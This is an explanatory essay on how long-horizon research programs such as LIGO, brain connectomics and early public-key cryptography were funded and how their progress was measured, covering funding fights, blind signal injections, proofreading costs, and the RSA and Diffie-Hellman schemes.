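Weiss's detector began as an exercise for his students. Bartusiak (2000) describes in *Dissonant Chords* how Weiss asked a relativity class to imagine three masses hanging in an L and to calculate how the distances between them would change as a gravitational wave passed. In the real instrument, a laser beam splits in two, and each half travels down one arm of the L and reflects off a mirror at the end. The halves cancel when they recombine. If a wave makes one arm longer and the other shorter, the halves no longer cancel completely, and some light reaches a sensor. In 1972 Weiss published a study of the noise that such an instrument would have to overcome. A few years later Kip Thorne, a theorist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), estimated that it would need to detect strains of 10⁻²¹ or smaller, a million times smaller than those Weber had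 reported.

The idea had an unusually well-placed supporter in Rich Isaacson, who reviewed proposals at the NSF and had written his doctoral thesis on gravitational waves. Weiss told MPR News' *Billion-dollar gamble* (2019) that his proposal would normally have been "dead on arrival". Isaacson steered the research through prototypes, expert panels and feasibility studies for almost three decades, officially spending about half his working time on it. The NSF had funded early studies since 1975, according to SpaceNews, and in 1979 it began funding laser detector research at Caltech and MIT. In 1983 its physics advisers warned that the strength of the signals and the technical advance needed to detect them were both uncertain. They still recommended a substantial investment, noting that nobody else was funding ground-based gravitational physics.

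The National Science Board, which governs the NSF, approved LIGO's construction in 1990, but Congress refused to pay for it. One member of a House subcommittee asked the NSF's director what "the great loss" would be if LIGO was never built. AIP's *LIGO* (1999), a history of the funding fight, records that the project received only $500,000 that year.

Some of the most damaging criticism came from other scientists. Astronomers worried that LIGO would take money from telescopes, which were certain to see something. In March 1991 the astrophysicist Tony Tyson told a House committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to measure the waves, and that small projects would be a better use of the money. The Scientist's *Notebook* reported that the NSF's new director, Walter Massey, blamed such testimony for a House panel's decision to remove LIGO's funds. "This type of behavior is not helpful,"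 he told the National Science Board.

Tyson had a point about the first detectors. LIGO's own 1989 proposal said it was only possible that they would detect anything, and that a later, more advanced pair would have a good chance. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether to pay for an instrument that would probably find nothing in order to learn how to build one that would detect gravitational waves.

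The NSF answered its critics with expert endorsements and local politics. In 1991 the House again cut LIGO to $500,000, but the Senate approved the full $23.5 million request and the final bill kept it. In February 1992 Massey announced the sites, in Washington state and Louisiana, alongside members of Congress from both, and the speakers emphasized the benefits to the local economies. Inside Science concluded that LIGO survived because of politics, not scientific merit. But the Senate approved the money months before the announcement, so local interest can't be the whole explanation, although some senators may have hoped for a site. In 1995 the NSF created a separate account for building large facilities, according to the National Academies' *Executive Summary* of a report on such projects. The account later paid for most of LIGO's upgrade, so LIGO competed less directly with ordinary research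 grants.

### Finding people for a project without results

Physicists used to working in small groups struggled to run what became the largest project the NSF had ever undertaken. In 1987 an expert panel recommended two full-sized detectors but insisted that LIGO appoint a single director first. The first director, Robbie Vogt, and one of the chief experimenters, Ronald Drever, both lost their positions in the early 1990s. In *Thomas A. Tombrello Oral History Interview on LIGO*, Tombrello (1998), a Caltech colleague, discussed the trouble over tenure that the LIGO physicist Fred Raab had. Raab became head of the Washington site.

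LIGO then benefited when Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993. Barry Barish, who had been leading the design of one of the collider's detectors, took over LIGO a few months later and hired some of the engineers who had lost their jobs. Barish (2017) says in *Ligo and the Discovery of Gravitational Waves, II* that the larger staff and sturdier design raised LIGO's construction cost by about $100 million, to almost $300 million.

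Barish also made an unusual request that the NSF commit to research on the second generation of detectors before anyone had formally proposed them, so that the people who built the first generation would have a reason to stay. The NSF agreed, and Barish considers this crucial to LIGO's success. In 1997 he proposed opening the scientific work to anyone who could contribute, without requiring them to bring equipment or money. The resulting collaboration had more than 1,200 members by 2017.

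### Strain, noise and range

Each of LIGO's arms is 4 km long. A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes its length by

10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

which is a few thousandths of the width of a proton. The ground at even a quiet site moves by about a millionth of a metre, hundreds of billions of times as much.

Although the staff couldn't detect a wave, they could measure the noise that hid it. The 1989 proposal contained a *noise budget*, a graph of how much noise each known disturbance should add at each frequency. Ground vibration would dominate at low frequencies, heat in the mirrors' suspensions around 100 Hz, and the random arrival of photons above 200 Hz. Once a detector was running, the staff could compare its actual noise with the budget and look for the cause wherever it was too high.

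They could also convert the noise into a range, the maximum distance at which the instrument could detect two merging neutron stars. A wave's strain halves when the distance to its source doubles, so a detector ten times as sensitive can detect the same merger ten times as far away. In August 2017, LIGO and its European counterpart, Virgo, recorded a neutron-star merger about 130 million light-years away. A detector with a tenth of the sensitivity would have recorded an equally clear signal only if the merger had been about 13 million light-years away.

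The number of mergers within range grows much faster than the range itself, because it depends on volume, which grows with the cube of distance. Suppose a detector's range contains an average of one merger a century, and that mergers are spread evenly through space:

| Sensitivity | Volume searched | Average number of mergers | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 a century | 1% |
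| 2 | 8 | 8 a century | 8% |
| 3 | 27 | 27 a century | 24% |
| 5 | 125 | 1.25 a year | 71% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 a year | almost 100% |

A team that doubles its detector's sensitivity has done excellent work but will probably still detect nothing that year. The same steady progress later produces more detections than anyone can study individually. LIGO's managers spent so much time working on the detectors instead of collecting data because sensitivity determines the volume of space they can search. Doubling the sensitivity multiplies the expected number of mergers detected by eight, while running for twice as long only doubles it.

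### Six runs without a detection

The first generation, Initial LIGO, began searching in 2002. Over the next several years its operators completed six runs and detected no gravitational waves. Between runs they reduced the noise, and by the end they had nearly reached the sensitivity they had originally promised.

The researchers also published their null results. If a type of event were common enough, the detectors would have recorded it, so each run without a detection set an upper limit on how often it could happen. The limits gave young researchers papers to write, and some constrained published theories. But these were modest by-products of an observatory that had cost $300 million.

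Initial LIGO's runs were weak evidence against the approach because its builders had expected them to find little. Suppose a funder was 90% sure that the approach was sound, and thought that, if it was, Initial LIGO had a 10% chance of detecting something. After it found nothing, the funder should still be about 89% sure. Advanced LIGO, the second generation, would be a much tougher test. If a sound approach gave it a 99% chance of a detection, finding nothing would cut the funder's confidence from 89% to about 7%.

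The NSF had to decide on the upgrade before the project had detected anything. Barish said in LC NewsLine's *A dream comes true* (2016) that the NSF supported the project despite its lack of success. The NSF had accepted in advance that the first detectors might find nothing, so the project hadn't broken a promise when they found nothing.

### The secret signal of 2010

After years of seeing only noise, the scientists needed to know whether they would recognise a real wave. In the last run they held a planted test, in which organisers secretly insert a known signal to see whether researchers find it. (AI researchers now do something similar with faults in models.) *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, a presentation about the exercise, describes the rules. Only three or four people would know what they had inserted, if anything, and they would record it in a sealed envelope. The detectors' data files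 would also record any insertion, so the analysts promised not to look at the channels containing that record. If the envelope was empty, the scientists would submit their paper as it stood.

On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors, and more weakly in Virgo. Its frequency rose as theory predicts for two merging objects. The scientists on duty recognised the pattern within minutes, and they alerted telescopes to search the part of the sky it seemed to come from. That area was in the constellation Canis Major, so the signal became known as the Big Dog.

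The analysts spent the next six months treating the signal as real. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, searched for faults in the instruments and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. A separate committee checked their work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, in front of 300 people in California and another 100 on video, LIGO's director opened the envelope and told them the signal was fake. LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes the disappointment and an embarrassing mistake. The organisers had used old software with two errors, which explained why the analysts had misidentified one of the objects and placed the source in the wrong part of the sky.

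LIGO (2017) argued in a slide presentation that the scheme was ingenious because its secrecy gave every scientist a reason to doubt their own view. Neither those hoping for a Nobel Prize nor those inclined to dismiss the signal could be sure whether it was real.

The Big Dog showed that the analysts could find a strong signal of the expected kind and agree on what it was. Because it was a single loud example, it gave little evidence of how many faint signals they were missing. Its creators built it from the same theory the analysts used in their search, so the test would not have exposed an error in that theory. It also gave no evidence about whether mergers happened often enough within range.

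A planted signal would not have caught Weber's mistake either, since someone who sees signals everywhere will also find the planted one. To guard against false alarms, LIGO's analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's by more than a wave would need to travel between them, so any match that remained had to be a coincidence. By repeating this with many shifts, they could use a few weeks of data to estimate how often noise alone would produce a false alarm over thousands of years.

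### The first detection

Advanced LIGO recorded its first wave on 14 September 2015, within days of starting to take data. Nearly identical signals reached the two sites 7 milliseconds apart. Their strain was about 10⁻²¹, the level Thorne had said detectors would need to reach. Using 16 days of data, the analysts calculated that noise would produce a match this good less than once in 22,500 years. The wave came from the merger of two black holes, each about 30 times the mass of the sun, 1.3 billion light-years away.

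Many of the physicists had expected to detect neutron stars first, because they had seen pairs of them in our galaxy. They had no reliable estimate for black holes, and the ones they detected were heavier than most had expected. Heavy pairs produce strong waves at low frequencies, where better protection from ground vibrations had improved the new detectors most, by a factor of about 100 according to Barish.

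LIGO was a favourable case because Einstein's theory predicted the form of the signal and, for a given pair of objects at a given distance, its strength. The physicists therefore knew decades in advance what the instrument had to achieve. Rewarding them for lowering the noise was also fairly safe, since a detector needs low noise to work. The number of mergers was the least certain part. If they had been a thousand times rarer than hoped, the tenfold gain in sensitivity, which multiplies the volume searched by a thousand, would only have made up the difference, and Advanced LIGO might also have found nothing.

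LIGO announced 161 new detections in May 2026, bringing the total to 390. The paper behind the announcement, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), more cautiously calls them candidates and includes any that are at least 50% likely to be real. The count covers data only up to January 2025, and LIGO plans to release the rest of the data from that observing run in December 2026.

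## Connectomics: mapping every connection in a brain

LIGO's physicists could calculate how sensitive a detector had to be before it was likely to find anything. Neuroscientists who map brains can also measure their progress, by counting the neurons they have traced and estimating how many remain. But they disagree about how much a finished map will explain.

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Some researchers want to use it as a reference, as geneticists use a genome, and they reach their final goal when the map is finished. Others hope to use it to work out how a brain produces behaviour, or to run a copy of the brain on a computer. For them the map is only a proxy milestone, and they have no agreed way to measure how much closer it brings them to those goals.

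### Slicing, photographing and tracing

Researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, which can resolve individual synapses. Software stacks the photographs, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses. People then proofread the result, rejoining neurons that the software has broken into pieces and separating those it has merged.

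*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the mapping of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A machine cut the block into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row could make neurons impossible to follow. Five electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images.

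The software traced dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, very accurately. It did worse with axons, the long and often very thin fibres that carry signals away. Each axon that people proofread needed between 100 and 1,000 corrections. A full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 corrections a week, so one axon can take from a day to two weeks.

### What a partial map can't answer

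A partial map is useful for studying small local circuits, but many questions concern pathways that cross the whole brain. A map of a random half of an animal's neurons would include all four cells of a given four-cell pathway only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Real partial maps cover continuous blocks of tissue, so they capture short pathways more often than this and long ones less often.

Fly researchers ran into this limit with the "hemibrain", a map of part of a fly's brain released in 2020. It contained about 20,000 largely complete neurons and quickly became indispensable. But it left out most of a region where taste signals enter the brain and many commands to the body leave it, so nobody could use it to trace a taste all the way to a movement. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) adds that recordings from living flies show sensory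 and movement signals across nearly the entire brain.

The mouse block is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, so many axons run off its edge. Even inside the block, Bae and colleagues could trace only part of each neuron's output. One fully proofread neuron formed 1,412 output synapses, of which 1,053 led to an identifiable cell and the rest ended on loose fragments.

### The worm, the fly and the mouse

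The first connectome to be mapped was that of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose the animal in the 1960s at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, partly because it has so few neurons. His colleagues first tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't do the job. They then printed photographs of worm slices and followed each neuron by hand with coloured pens, which took 15 years. The map that John White and others published in 1986 combined slices from five worms, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

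A committee that reviewed grants every three years would have struggled to justify the project. The laboratory had long-term support from Britain's Medical Research Council and was used to problems that took a long time to solve. Brenner's group also studied the worm's genes and development, so it had results to publish while the tracing continued.

Nobody completed another adult animal's connectome for 38 years. Tracing a larger brain by hand was impractical, and Dorkenwald and colleagues attribute much of the scepticism about connectomics to the lack of technology for doing it any other way. Better microscopes and tracing software eventually made it possible to map the adult fruit fly's brain. One group released images of a whole female fly brain in 2018, and an online community called FlyWire proofread the software's tracing. At first, fly laboratories corrected the neurons they already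 wanted to study, so the work helped their research long before the map was complete. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge, helped by volunteers, later corrected most of the remaining neurons.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, funded the mouse project, MICrONS, in the hope that studying the cortex would improve machine learning. Press reports at the launch in 2016 put the budget at about $100 million. In 1979 Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had given "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of the impossible. MICrONS came close to producing both. Before cutting up the brain, researchers recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, according to Princeton University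 (2025). The program also produced software that the FlyWire community used to finish the fly map.

| | Roundworm | Fruit fly brain | Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1986 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Neurons | about 300 | 139,255 | about 120,000 |
| Synapses | about 5,000 chemical, 600 electrical | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | 524 million detected |
| Work | 15 years | about 33 person-years of proofreading | 7 years from recording to publication |
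| Cost | about $5 million in 2025 dollars | about $3 million for proofreading | about $100 million for the program |

These figures cover different things. The worm figure multiplies Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate of $16,500 per neuron by 300. The fly figure assumes $100,000 per person-year and leaves out the imaging. The mouse figure includes recordings, new software and research on machine learning. The mouse map is also much less complete than the fly map. By September 2024 its contributors had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and many of those axons were incomplete.

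### Three measures of progress

The simplest proxy milestone is the volume of tissue imaged. The mouse block is about fifty times as large as the synapse-bearing parts of the fly's brain. A cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex is about as large as the mouse block, but its first release contained only 104 proofread neurons out of about 16,000. Volume measures progress in imaging but not in tracing, which is usually harder.

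Error-free tracing length is the average distance that software follows a neuron before making a mistake. In 2018 Google researchers reported 1.1 mm in a songbird's brain. If a program makes one error per millimetre, at random, its chance of perfectly tracing a neuron *L* millimetres long is e^(−*L*). That is about 12% for a neuron of 2.1 mm, roughly the average in the fly's central brain, and about 1 in 160 million for the longest excitatory axon in the mouse block, at 18.9 mm. A program with a tenth as many errors would have an 81% chance with the fly neuron and 15% with the mouse axon. So software good enough for a fly can still leave an enormous amount of work in a mouse.

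The average length also doesn't reflect how many synapses each error cuts off. A mistake near the cell body can cut off thousands, while one at the tip of a branch may lose only a few. The average can also be high when the software misses many of the fine twigs on which neurons receive signals. In the fly map, about 94% of the sending sides of synapses belong to a proofread neuron, but only 45% of the receiving sides do. To limit spurious connections, Dorkenwald and colleagues usually count a connection only if it has at least five synapses, which makes the map more reliable for strong connections than for weak ones.

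Cost per neuron is the measure closest to what a funder wants to know. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that, after inflation, it has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. But neurons vary greatly in size. Those in the fly's optic lobes, which process vision, average 0.69 mm in length, a third of the length of those in its central brain. A team judged on cost per neuron would therefore have an incentive to choose an animal with small neurons. A low cost also doesn't show whether the map records what a researcher needs to explain the brain.

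### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Sceptics point out that scientists have had the worm's connectome for forty years and still can't use it to predict most of what the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. Its model can crawl, but it doesn't reproduce how worms follow smells, seek comfortable temperatures or learn. The modellers had to borrow values from other species for many of the model's electrical properties.

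An experiment in 2023 gave the sceptics stronger evidence. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording from the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. These chemicals include more than 300 neuropeptides, and the map doesn't show where they go.

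Zanichelli and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of recordings. The best efforts have recorded about half of a worm's neurons at once. Without more complete recordings, modellers can't set the strength of each connection or check the finished model. This is a fair defence of the map as a starting point, but in making it Zanichelli and colleagues concede the sceptics' main point, that the wiring diagram alone wasn't enough.

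### Predicting a fly's neural activity

In 2024 several groups tested how much they could predict from a fly's wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of 64 types of neuron in the circuits that detect motion. They took the connections from the connectome but left the properties of individual neurons and synapses unknown, then trained the model to detect movement in videos without using any recordings from real flies. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with measurements of real ones from 26 earlier studies.

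Training on a task filled in much of what the map left out, but the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. For other parts of the brain, nobody may know which task to train a model on. The model also used a standard template for the visual system, so it doesn't describe the brain of any particular fly.

Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled almost the whole fly brain without training it on a task. Each artificial neuron added up its incoming signals and fired when the total passed a threshold. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the predicted chemical messenger determined whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They confirmed some of the model's predictions by using light to activate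 neurons in living flies. The model also identified a circuit for grooming the antennae.

Feeding and grooming are favourable tests because the path from sensation to movement is fairly direct. The model relied on statistical predictions of which chemical messengers the neurons use, and it left out learning and most of the slower chemical signals that change a fly's state.

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) took a bigger risk by predicting from the wiring that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it see shapes and respond to the orientation of what it sees. Experimenters can now test this by recording from those cells. A correct prediction made before the recordings exist is better evidence for connectomics than a model that agrees with old data, because the modeller has no known answer to aim for.

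Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same map. Network analyses of the fly connectome find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean signals spread easily across the brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled the activity those connections might produce and found small groups of neurons, each with little effect on the others. To settle the question, experimenters will have to stimulate neurons and measure the effects.

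The 2024 studies are evidence against the claim that researchers can learn nothing about activity from wiring, but they don't show that wiring is sufficient. The fly map omits electrical synapses, which its images weren't sharp enough to show, and no still image can record how connections change as an animal learns. Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a related problem even though they know the exact strength of every connection.

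### The price of a whole mouse brain

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced that Google, the Janelia research campus and others had mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far. The map contains 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, which helps control the legs and wings, so researchers can follow many pathways beyond the brain.

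The next major target is a whole mouse brain. In 2020, about two dozen researchers called for the resources to map one, and one of them, Jeff Lichtman, told the Simons Foundation (2021) that it was "too big a project for any individual to take on". The Cambridge laboratory that mapped the worm also wants to map a whole brain, according to CUHP's *The Connectome for Beginners*. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends a timeline of 10 to 15 years and estimates that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology available at the time. The fly map suggests that this estimate is plausible, because a mouse's brain is about 6,500 times as large, and if proofreading grew in proportion, the fly's 33 person-years would become about 215,000.

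*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts Wellcome's figures into a budget of $300 million for imaging, $800 million for software tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. The proofreading range is rough even for such a forecast, since the same chart also gives $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, or $14 billion to $30 billion.

Payne works at E11 Bio, a focused research organization (a non-profit that operates like a start-up to build a particular technology). E11 Bio wants to remove most of the proofreading by making each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which show up as colours under a microscope. If software loses track of an axon, it can look for the same combination further on. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations. If every combination were equally likely, about a quarter of the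 neurons in a block of 84,000 would share theirs with at least one other. That may be good enough when the matching neurons are far apart, but a whole mouse brain will need many more combinations. Payne predicted in December 2024 that the method could produce a mouse connectome within five years and cut the cost at least a hundredfold. E11 Bio was looking for partners at the time, so the prediction was also meant to attract them.

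AI has already reduced the need for proofreading. In the mouse block, an automated program made more than 164,000 corrections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer tracing methods reduce the most important errors by at least 90%, so proofreading a cubic millimetre costs about as much as imaging it. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Payne's budget would fall to about $1.4 billion. But nobody has tested these methods at that scale, and current projects aim for about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain.

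A mouse map could also be harder to use than a fly map. Many types of fly neuron consist of only a few cells that behave much the same in every fly, so a laboratory can apply one animal's map to another. In a mouse's cortex, a single type includes a huge number of cells that respond differently. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that researchers need to record activity and map connections in the same animal. Researchers can do that for a small block of tissue, but recording every neuron in a living mouse's brain is far beyond present methods. The value of a whole-brain mouse map will depend heavily on whether researchers can learn from smaller animals how to infer a neuron's activity from its structure.

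### Flies that walk on a screen

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food beside a display of flickering neurons. The company's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes the video as astonishing at first glance.

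Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains how the demonstration worked. Eon had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body that already contained routines for walking and grooming. The brain model acted mostly as a switch that chose between them. The flickering neurons came from Lappalainen's separate model of the visual system and weren't controlling the body. Carboncopies promotes research on brain emulation, so it had every reason to welcome a real success. Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon privately, told the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

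Biologists at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx*, in which they used trainable artificial networks to connect a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They trained the combined system to walk, and it did, even though worms have no legs. Walking is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain, because the trainable parts can learn to compensate for the wrong connectome.

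The experiment lacked an important control. The researchers suggested that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but a reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tried one. Another reviewer noted that a worm's crawling and a fly's walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have contributed something. Shuffling the connections would help settle this, because if a fly walks equally well with shuffled connections, its walking is no evidence that the original wiring matters.

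The male fly map set off another round of demonstrations in September, in which virtual flies appeared to play video games, control a robot and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026) enjoyed the jokes, but found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate didn't link sensation to movement in a full loop. The creator of one demonstration, of a fly playing a rhythm game, admitted that the virtual fly was overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others.

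## Cryptography: from public-key encryption to defences against future computers

Encryption turns a message into a form that only the intended recipient can read. An attacker can prove that it has failed by reading the message. If no one reports a failure, the encryption may be working, or an attacker may have broken it and kept quiet. Cryptographers can therefore never demonstrate that they have succeeded, whereas researchers mapping a mouse's brain can do so by finishing the map.

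Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that nobody can refute the claim that a security precaution is necessary, because that would take a system that lacks it and is known to be secure. Breaking a system that uses a set of precautions, however, refutes the claim that they are enough. Experts therefore learn which defences fall short but have no similar way to learn which ones are useless. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. On this view, a scheme earns trust by surviving attacks, which takes years and requires capable people willing to attack it. In the United States, cryptography was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA) until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

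### A rejected idea

Until then, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key, the number that locks and unlocks a message. Armies sent keys by courier, which is impractical for the public. If every pair in a network of 1,000 people needs its own key, that makes about half a million keys (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2).

In autumn 1974, Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a course project on how two strangers could agree on a key while someone listened to everything they sent. His instructor rejected the proposal and showed little interest in a simpler version, so Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea.

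In Merkle's method, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each hiding a different key. Bob picks one at random and solves it by trial and error, which takes about half a million guesses. He uses the key inside to encrypt a test message, and Alice tries her keys until she finds the one he used. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle Bob chose and must solve about half a million of them. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) calculated that at 10,000 guesses a second, Bob would need about a minute and the eavesdropper about a year.

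Merkle sent a paper to a leading computing journal in August 1975. In *Public-Key Cryptography*, he recalls that an anonymous expert advised against publication because it was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking". In the rejection letter, Graham (1975), the editor, was bothered that he cited no earlier work, but there was none to cite. She also asked whether an enemy could set many machines to work on the puzzles at once. This was a fair question, because 1,000 machines would cut the eavesdropper's year to about seven hours. The journal published the paper in April 1978, after other people had made the subject famous.

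Two of them were Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford. Most of Hellman's colleagues had told him he was crazy to compete with the NSA's budget, he wrote in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), and that the agency would classify anything good he found. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, proposed giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message to them and a private one that decrypts it. They had no working scheme of this kind. They did have a much better way than Merkle's to agree on a shared key, which works like this with very small numbers:

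1. Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime 23 and the number 5.
2. Alice secretly picks 4. She calculates 5⁴, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 4.
3. Bob secretly picks 3 and sends Alice the remainder of 5³, which is 10.
4. Alice raises 10 to the power 4, and Bob raises 4 to the power 3. Both get a remainder of 18, which is their key.

An eavesdropper sees the 4 and the 10 but needs one of the secret powers. When the prime is 23, anyone can find those by trial. For a prime about 1,000 bits long, Diffie estimated that Alice would need about 2,000 multiplications and the eavesdropper more than 10³⁰ operations, using the methods of 1988. *Some Quotes* reproduces comments from one reviewer of the paper, who was "unconvinced" by its techniques.

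In the spring of 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a full public-key scheme, RSA. The recipient multiplies two secret primes, say 17 and 31, and publishes the product, 527, along with an exponent, 7. To send the message 2, the sender calculates 2⁷ and takes the remainder after dividing by 527, which gives 128. The recipient uses the primes to work out a private exponent, 343, that turns 128 back into 2. Anyone who can factor 527 can do the same, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

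### Little demand and a dispute over grants

When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, but hardly any of them were customers. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* finds that public-key cryptography had little noticeable effect on society in its first decade. RSA was about a thousand times slower than conventional encryption, and banks distrusted new algorithms. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, had feared that foreign governments would quickly adopt the new methods, but he later told *Stanford Magazine* ("Keeping Secrets", 2014) that "you had a supply but no demand for it". That changed in March 1995, when Netscape added public-key encryption to its web browser so that people could send credit card numbers safely.

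Cryptography research was cheap enough to continue for nearly twenty years before it had a mass market. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted only a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. They needed salaries and small grants, some of them from the NSF, which also funded LIGO.

The NSA tried to gain some control over those grants. In 1977 the NSF agreed to send it proposals on cryptography for review, but said it would ignore any unexplained advice to reject one. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest and offered to fund the work itself. Adleman feared that the agency would then classify his results, and the NSF paid for both projects. Under a voluntary compromise, authors also began sending papers to the NSA before publication. Wallerstein reports that the agency raised concerns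 about two of the first 46 or so.

The NSA had already missed a more important proposal. According to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine, the agency approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because his wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Funders usually ask for specific proposals, but a more specific one here might have stopped the research.

British intelligence had known the central ideas for years. At GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, everyone assumed that secret communication needed a shared secret. James Ellis, who worked there, says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report. It described a phone line on which the recipient adds noise to drown out the speaker and then subtracts it, so no shared key is needed. By 1970 Ellis had proved that encryption could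 work in a similar way, though his proof used imaginary look-up tables far too large to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the same key exchange as Diffie and Hellman.

The British government disclosed this only in 1997. Hannigan (2016), then GCHQ's director, wrote in *Front doors and strong locks* that little came of it at first partly because computer processing was expensive. But van Oorschot also notes that the secret group never proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message. Browsers and software updates now depend on them. GCHQ had a head start of several years, but many more people in open research were thinking about how to use the idea.

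### Merkle's bets

Open researchers could also attack one another's schemes. Merkle had designed a public-key scheme from the knapsack problem, which is the task of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem seems very hard in general, but it is easy if each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. With the list 171, 197, 459, 1191 and 2410, a total of 3798 must include 2410, because the other four add up to only 2018. The same reasoning then picks out 1191 and 197. Merkle took an easy list, disguised it by multiplying every number by a secret factor and keeping only the remainders after division by another number, and published the result as the key. He offered $100 to anyone who could break the scheme.

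Shamir won the money in 1982. At a conference that year, Adleman used an Apple II computer to solve a disguised knapsack, and its answer matched one in a sealed envelope. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version with several layers of disguise. Ernie Brickell won that prize in 1984, after breaking forty layers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

The general knapsack problem remained as hard as before, because the attackers had defeated only the disguise. A designer who builds on a famous hard problem still has to show that breaking the scheme requires solving that problem.

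### Security as a game

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, showed how to do this. They defined what it means for encryption to be secure, then proved that a particular scheme met the definition if a certain mathematical problem was hard. Cryptographers usually state an equivalent definition as a game:

1. The defender generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
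2. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
3. The defender tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

An attacker who knows nothing will be right half the time, so the measure of success is

advantage = |probability of a correct guess − ½|

The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of every such power.

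The attacker always wins this game against RSA as described above. The attacker chooses the messages 2 and 3, encrypts both with the public key to get 128 and 79, and sees which result matches the ciphertext. A secure scheme must therefore use random numbers, so that the same message looks different each time it is encrypted.

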